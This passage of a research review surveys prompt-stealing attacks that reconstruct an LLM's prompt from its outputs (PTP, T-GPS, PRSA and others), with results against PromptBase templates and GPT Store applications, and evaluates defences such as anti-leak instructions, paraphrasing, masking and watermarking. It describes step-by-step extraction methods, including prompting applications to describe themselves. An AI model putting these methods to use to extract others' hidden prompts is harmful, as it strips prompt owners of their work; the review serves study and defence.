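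In tests on a very small model, SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of inputs of up to ten random tokens when it had the full scores for one output token. It recovered 3.6% when it had 25 tokens of output text and no scores. Ordinary language was easier to recover than random tokens, but length was the greater obstacle. SODA exactly recovered none of 5,000 realistic inputs of 15 to 24 tokens, which are shorter than most prompts worth stealing, although it found scattered pieces of private information in them.

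Some research uses the model's internals. For example, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, work from the internal vectors of GPT-2's last layer, which an attacker reading a web page never sees.

Inv²A, an inverter that Ye and colleagues published in November 2025, takes only text as input but uses the target model's weights. A trained encoder turns the answer into vectors, and the target model generates the prompt from them. In a test with one answer per prompt, Inv²A had a BLEU score of 41.8 and recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly, compared with 35.3 and 4.0% for output2prompt. It recovered 0.4% of system prompts exactly, using several outputs for each.

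The target's own weights may matter less than the design suggests. When Ye and colleagues used a different open model, Qwen2, to write the prompts, BLEU fell only from 35.2 to 33.4. An attacker might therefore get most of the benefit against a closed model by using an open model to write the prompts, but would still need answers from the target for training.

### Newer methods that work from text alone

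*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) reconstructs a prompt from five answers, without any training. Its method is close to Sha and Zhang's drafting step, but it tests its guesses. GPT-3.5 proposes five candidate prompts, and the method runs each one and scores the new answer by how many words it shares with the original answers. GPT-3.5 then describes how the answers differ and uses those differences to revise the candidates. After five rounds and about 230 queries, the method returns the candidate with the best score.

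One of their examples shows why several answers help. From a single answer about start-up ideas, GPT-3.5 drafted a prompt that mentioned customer service and cybersecurity, which were in that answer but not in the target prompt. When it had five answers to compare, it left those details out.

On a mixed set of 100 prompts, the same reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 90.1 with one embedding model and 71.2 with another. Across their test sets, Li and Klabjan report an average improvement over output2prompt of 6.2% on answers from Llama-2 Chat and 10.9% on answers from GPT-3.5. They appear to have given output2prompt the same five answers as their own method, although it was built for 64. They consider 64 unrealistic, which is reasonable for published text. When they gave output2prompt all 64 outputs in a test on system prompts, their method led by 2.3% or 8.1%, depending on the embedding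 model.

The newest text-only method is previous-token prediction (PTP), which Suhail, Naidu and colleagues published in *PTP* in July 2026. A normal language model predicts the next token, but PTP trains a new model to predict the previous one, so it can start from a single answer and continue backwards into the prompt. To create training text, the researchers had the target model continue from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then reversed the results. They finished training on 400 real ShareGPT prompts and the target's answers to them.

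PTP was tested on 100 other short ShareGPT prompts, with answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. It scored 63.1 BLEU, against 40.6 for an output2prompt model that had also trained on the 400 prompts. output2prompt had the higher cosine similarity, 89.4 to 86.1. PTP was better at recovering the wording, but not clearly better at recovering the meaning.

Suhail and colleagues describe the results as near-exact and report an "exact match" of 64.8, which is probably the share of tokens that were correct. It can't be the percentage of prompts that PTP recovered in full. Each perfect prompt would score 100 on token overlap, so the average overlap would be at least 64.8, but they report 63.6. The high BLEU score still suggests that many reconstructions were very close to the target.

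PTP's accuracy also depends on the target. When the same kind of inverter was given Llama-2 Chat's answers, BLEU fell to 17. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in architecture and in how the two models divide text into tokens. Recovering exact tokens requires access to the target's tokenizer, which divides the text. Training also requires about 38 million tokens of the target's output for each pass through its vocabulary. Collecting that much output is easy with a small open model, but it would be slow and conspicuous with a commercial service.

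## Results on prompts people share and sell, and the defences tried

Most tests of prompt stealing have used short prompts from research datasets, such as "What are the three primary colors?" Tan and colleagues compared three of these datasets with 15,140 prompts that real users had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. The shared prompts averaged 77 words, and some had as many as 1,200, while the research datasets averaged 7, 14 and 23.

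Shared prompts also tend to combine several instructions. In one, the model must act as an expert marketing manager, write a strategy that follows a particular sales formula, and present it in a two-column table without explaining what it is doing.

### Prompts that people share

Tan and colleagues first removed jailbreak prompts, prompts with blanks to fill in, prompts of fewer than five words and prompts longer than their own answers. To limit the cost, they tested the attacks on a random sample of 421 of the remaining 1,855 prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the answers and also served as the attacker's model. Removing prompts longer than their answers probably made stealing easier, because a short answer can't reveal everything in a long prompt. Removing prompts with blanks excluded templates, which make up most of what PromptBase sells.

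The results were poor. Yang Zhang co-wrote both the paper reporting them and the one that introduced the original attack. Sha and Zhang's drafting step, run without the classifiers, scored 0.157 on METEOR against the target prompts. DORY, a method that also uses the probability of each word in the answer, scored 0.184. Cosine similarity looked much better, at 0.78 for both.

A reconstructed prompt can have a high cosine similarity to the target and still miss much of its detail, as the stand-up routine about Putin showed. Another target prompt has the model play a Catholic priest who asks about the user's sins and advises how to atone for them. The draft asks for a script of a dialogue in a confessional. The setting is right, but a thief who used the draft would get a scene to read instead of a chatbot that hears confessions.

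Tan and colleagues then built a stronger attack, T-GPS, which revises the draft repeatedly:

1. The attacker's model drafts a prompt from the answer.
2. It runs the draft and describes in words how the new output differs from the original answer.
3. It rewrites the prompt to remove each difference, which produces several candidates.
4. The method runs the candidates and keeps the four whose outputs are most similar to the original answer.
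5. It repeats the comparison and rewriting, for six rounds in all, and returns the best prompt.

They call each description of a difference a "text gradient", after the numerical gradients used to adjust a model in training. The process resembles Li and Klabjan's method but needs only one answer. It takes about 250 requests and costs roughly $0.30 per prompt with GPT-3.5.

| Method | METEOR, prompt | Cosine, prompt | METEOR, output | Cosine, output |
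|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting step only | 0.157 | 0.780 | 0.310 | 0.872 |
| T-GPS with GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | 0.800 | 0.440 | 0.923 |
| T-GPS with GPT-4 Turbo | 0.260 | 0.801 | 0.586 | 0.953 |

The outputs improve much more than the prompts, partly because T-GPS chooses its candidates by the METEOR score and cosine similarity of their outputs. Using GPT-4 Turbo added 0.146 to the METEOR score for outputs but only 0.007 to the score for prompts, so the stronger model did little to recover the prompt's wording.

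Training a model on shared prompts didn't help either. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on 1,434 prompts and their answers, and the best model's reconstructed prompts had a METEOR score of 0.129. The training set was small, so we can't infer much from this result about an inverter trained on tens of thousands of shared prompts.

### General prompts and specific answers

A general prompt and a specific one can produce the same answer, so the attacker can't tell from the answer how general the target was. Tan and colleagues consider this the fundamental difficulty. In one of their examples, the target prompt asks for a new university course on any topic. GPT-3.5 answered with a course called "Future of Work: Navigating the Digital Landscape", and T-GPS produced a prompt that asks for that particular course. The new prompt reproduces the answer well but is useless to someone who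 wants a different course.

T-GPS tends to make this problem worse. When a candidate's output lacks a detail from the original answer, the method adds the detail to the prompt, even if the model had made it up. Their best and worst reconstructions, ranked by METEOR score for the prompt, show the effect:

- The best one had a target prompt that asks for a business plan for a freelancing platform and lists the sections to include. The answer used those sections as headings, so T-GPS could recover them. The score was 0.833 for the prompt and 0.432 for the output.
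- The worst one had a target prompt that asks, with a spelling mistake, for a "Perfect story". The answer was about a girl named Lily in a village between rolling hills, and T-GPS put Lily, the village and the hills into the prompt. The score was 0.046 for the prompt and 0.619 for the output.

Sha and Zhang prefer to judge a reconstructed prompt by the answer it produces, but here that would rank the failed reconstruction above the successful one. Comparing several answers would help, as it did for Li and Klabjan.

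A prompt with detailed, specific instructions is therefore easier to steal than a vague one. Tan and colleagues found that T-GPS's performance improved relative to the older attacks as the target prompts got longer. This is a problem for sellers, since detailed instructions are much of what a buyer pays for.

### Prompts that people sell

Unlike many Reddit posts, a marketplace listing gives the attacker the input that went with the sample output. PRSA, a two-phase attack that Yang and colleagues developed for marketplaces and application stores, uses this input to work out which details belong to the prompt.

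The first phase, generation, starts with about 50 public prompts from the target's category, such as email or advertising. A language model guesses each prompt from one input and output, runs its guess, and rates how much the new output differs from the original in features such as tone, structure and purpose. Features that differ noticeably go on a checklist for the category. To attack a target prompt, the model describes the sample output feature by feature and writes a prompt that follows those descriptions.

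The second phase, pruning, removes traces of the sample input. In one example, the target prompt is meant to produce colloquial copy with emojis and tags for any product, and the sample input is a mobile phone. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to infer the prompt, it wrote one for a "high-end smartphone". PRSA finds words in the reconstruction that are close in meaning to nouns in the input, tries replacing them with blanks, and keeps the version whose output best matches the sample output. A buyer can then fill the blank with another product, such as a laptop.

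The generation and pruning phases both helped. In a test on six categories, the outputs' similarity in meaning was 0.59 with neither phase, 0.68 with generation alone, 0.71 with pruning alone and 0.80 with both.

For the main test, Yang and colleagues bought 360 prompts from PromptBase, half for GPT-3.5 and half for GPT-4. They also attacked 100 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store that claimed to have instructions against revealing their prompts. They compared the outputs of the target and reconstructed prompts in meaning, grammar and structure, using two inputs and three outputs per input.

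The scores allow for the fact that a model gives different answers to the same prompt. For example, if the target prompt's outputs have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and the reconstruction's outputs have a similarity of 0.6 to them, the score is about 0.75. An attack succeeded if it scored at least 0.75 for meaning, 0.75 for grammar and 0.9 for structure. These are the success rates:

| Target | Sha and Zhang | output2prompt | PRSA |
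|---|---|---|---|
| PromptBase prompts for GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 31.7% |
| PromptBase prompts for GPT-4 | 17.8% | 8.9% | 46.1% |
| GPT Store applications | 14% | 39% | 52% |

The rates depend on the thresholds chosen, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than any single percentage. Twenty people rated outputs for 50 of the PromptBase prompts without knowing which method had produced them. Their ratings agreed with the ranking, and PRSA had the highest median score. They also noticed that the other methods' prompts often kept material from the sample input.

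Sha and Zhang hadn't released their code, so Yang and colleagues reimplemented their attack. They tried every prompt type and kept the best result, which gave the method an advantage by removing the type classifier's mistakes. But the method can't separate a template from its input, so it was poorly suited to these targets. output2prompt was at a disadvantage on PromptBase because it had one sample output instead of the 64 it was built for. It did much better on applications, where an attacker can request more outputs.

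PRSA can also prompt applications to describe themselves in as many sentences as possible, which makes this part of the test closer to prompt leaking. In Math, an application with more than a million conversations, PRSA uncovered a hidden feature that starts a story told in text art when the user types 4 in calculator mode. The developer confirmed the reconstructed prompt. An ordinary answer to a maths question would be unlikely to reveal this feature, so the attack probably got it from the application's description of itself.

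On the shared prompts, Tan and colleagues found PRSA only slightly better than the drafting step, with a METEOR score for prompts of at most 0.207. The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues had removed templates, which left little to prune, and prompts on the same topic varied so much that a checklist for one often didn't suit another. PRSA's advantage may be largely confined to commercial templates in well-defined categories.

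Stealing those templates is cheap. Including money spent on failed attempts, each successful copy cost 1.3% to 2.1% of the average price of a GPT-3.5 prompt and 11.6% to 12.3% of the price of a GPT-4 prompt. A thief who wanted to resell the copies would still have trouble telling good ones from bad, because each listing has only one sample to check them against.

### Why some prompts give themselves away

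Yang and colleagues explain PRSA's successes with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a prompt *P* and an output *Y*, it is

I(*P*; *Y*) = H(*P*) − H(*P* | *Y*)

where H(*P*) is the uncertainty about the prompt before seeing the output and H(*P* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the output reveals nothing about the prompt, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero. Yang and colleagues estimated it for their targets and found that it tended to be higher where the attack had succeeded.

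This fits the contrast between the business plan, whose headings repeated the prompt, and the story about Lily, which revealed almost nothing about the request. The finding is a correlation, though, and not a very surprising one. The estimate also rose when Yang and colleagues added PRSA's descriptions of tone, style and other features to the output. Those descriptions come from the output, so in principle they can't add information about the prompt. They probably just make the existing information easier to use.

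Yang and colleagues expect PRSA to fail when the output mostly reflects the user's input, as in simple question answering, or when it reveals little about the prompt's purpose.

### Newer models

No published work appears to have tested Sha and Zhang's attack, T-GPS or PRSA on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from PTP, the inverter that Suhail and colleagues trained on the small Qwen3-0.6B and also applied to answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

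The older results suggest that better models make prompts easier to steal, at least when the goal is to copy what a prompt does. Every method in the PRSA test did better on GPT-4 prompts than on GPT-3.5 prompts, although the two sets contained different prompts and GPT-4 was both the target and, for most methods, the attacker's model. A better model still can't recover how general the original prompt was, because the answer doesn't contain that information.

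### Changing the answer

Sha and Zhang tested three defences that someone could use before posting an answer. In the first, the user adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model not to leak information from it. In the second, the user explains prompt stealing to ChatGPT and asks it to rewrite the answer to defend against the attack. In the third, the user asks ChatGPT just to paraphrase the answer.

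They measured how well the defences preserved the answer as "utility", the cosine similarity between the defended and original answers. The table shows the results for ChatGPT's answers to RetrievalQA questions.

| Defence | Prompt similarity | Answer similarity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.768 | not applicable |
| Added instruction | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.723 |
| Rewrite aimed at the attack | 0.664 | 0.486 | 0.813 |
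| Plain paraphrase | 0.764 | 0.691 | 0.980 |

The paraphrase keeps the answer almost intact but gives little protection. On LLaMA's answers to Alpaca-GPT4 prompts, it even raised prompt similarity slightly, from 0.712 to 0.731. Sha and Zhang conclude that the defences achieve only a "subpar trade-off".

They also write that the added instruction protects better than rewriting but reduces utility more. The better protection shows only in prompt similarity. The rewrite aimed at the attack did more to lower answer similarity, their preferred measure, and preserved more utility in all four combinations of model and dataset. It looks like the better choice for someone who mainly wants to stop a thief from getting similar answers.

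With the added instruction, honest readers get an answer with a similarity of 0.723 to the original, lower than the 0.768 a thief would get by attacking the undefended answer. Some of the difference from the original may be ordinary variation, since the model writes a new answer and wouldn't repeat itself exactly even without the instruction. Sha and Zhang don't report how similar two undefended answers to the same prompt are, so it's unclear how much of the difference the instruction causes.

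The scores without a defence match those for direct prompts, so the test apparently did not cover role-based or in-context prompts. It also didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence and adjusted the request to ChatGPT accordingly.

Tan and colleagues suggest making the answer overlap less with the prompt, or adding distracting sentences to the answer. They tried these defences on a single answer, in which the model acts as a resilience coach. Removing the role-play, numbering and other formatting lowered the METEOR score for the prompt by 0.112 from 0.470. Replacing the opening and closing sentences about coaching with one about neuroscience lowered it by 0.190. They did not measure how much the changes made the answer worse for readers, though the second puts an irrelevant sentence about neuroscience into advice on resilience.

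A marketplace could hide part of the sample output instead. Yang and colleagues replaced random words with asterisks and ran PRSA on the rest. Hiding half the words reduced similarity of meaning and grammar by more than 20%, but structural similarity hardly changed. They judged the output unfriendly to users once more than 30% of it was hidden, based on its perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Hiding enough words to hinder the attack may therefore also drive away customers.

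### Marking the prompt

Watermarking could help a seller prove that a prompt was stolen, though it doesn't prevent the theft. Yang and colleagues tested PromptCARE, an existing method that adds triggers to a prompt so that a copy produces outputs with a detectable statistical pattern. They checked only reconstructions from successful attacks, in six categories, and found no reliable sign of the watermark in any category. PromptCARE was designed to detect copies that stay close to the original text, whereas PRSA writes a new prompt that does the same job.

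Image prompts may be easier to protect with watermarks. Deng and colleagues put a watermark into the features of the generated image and could still detect it reliably after various changes to the image.

*PromptCOS* (Yuchen Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a newer text watermark than PromptCARE, adds a few tokens to a system prompt, along with an instruction that makes the model produce a recognisable repeating signal under a certain condition. The paper reports an average watermark similarity of 99.3% and a loss of accuracy of at most 0.6%. The watermark could expose someone who had obtained the prompt's text through a leak. A prompt reconstructed from ordinary answers would probably contain neither the tokens nor the instruction, so the owner would have no watermark to detect.
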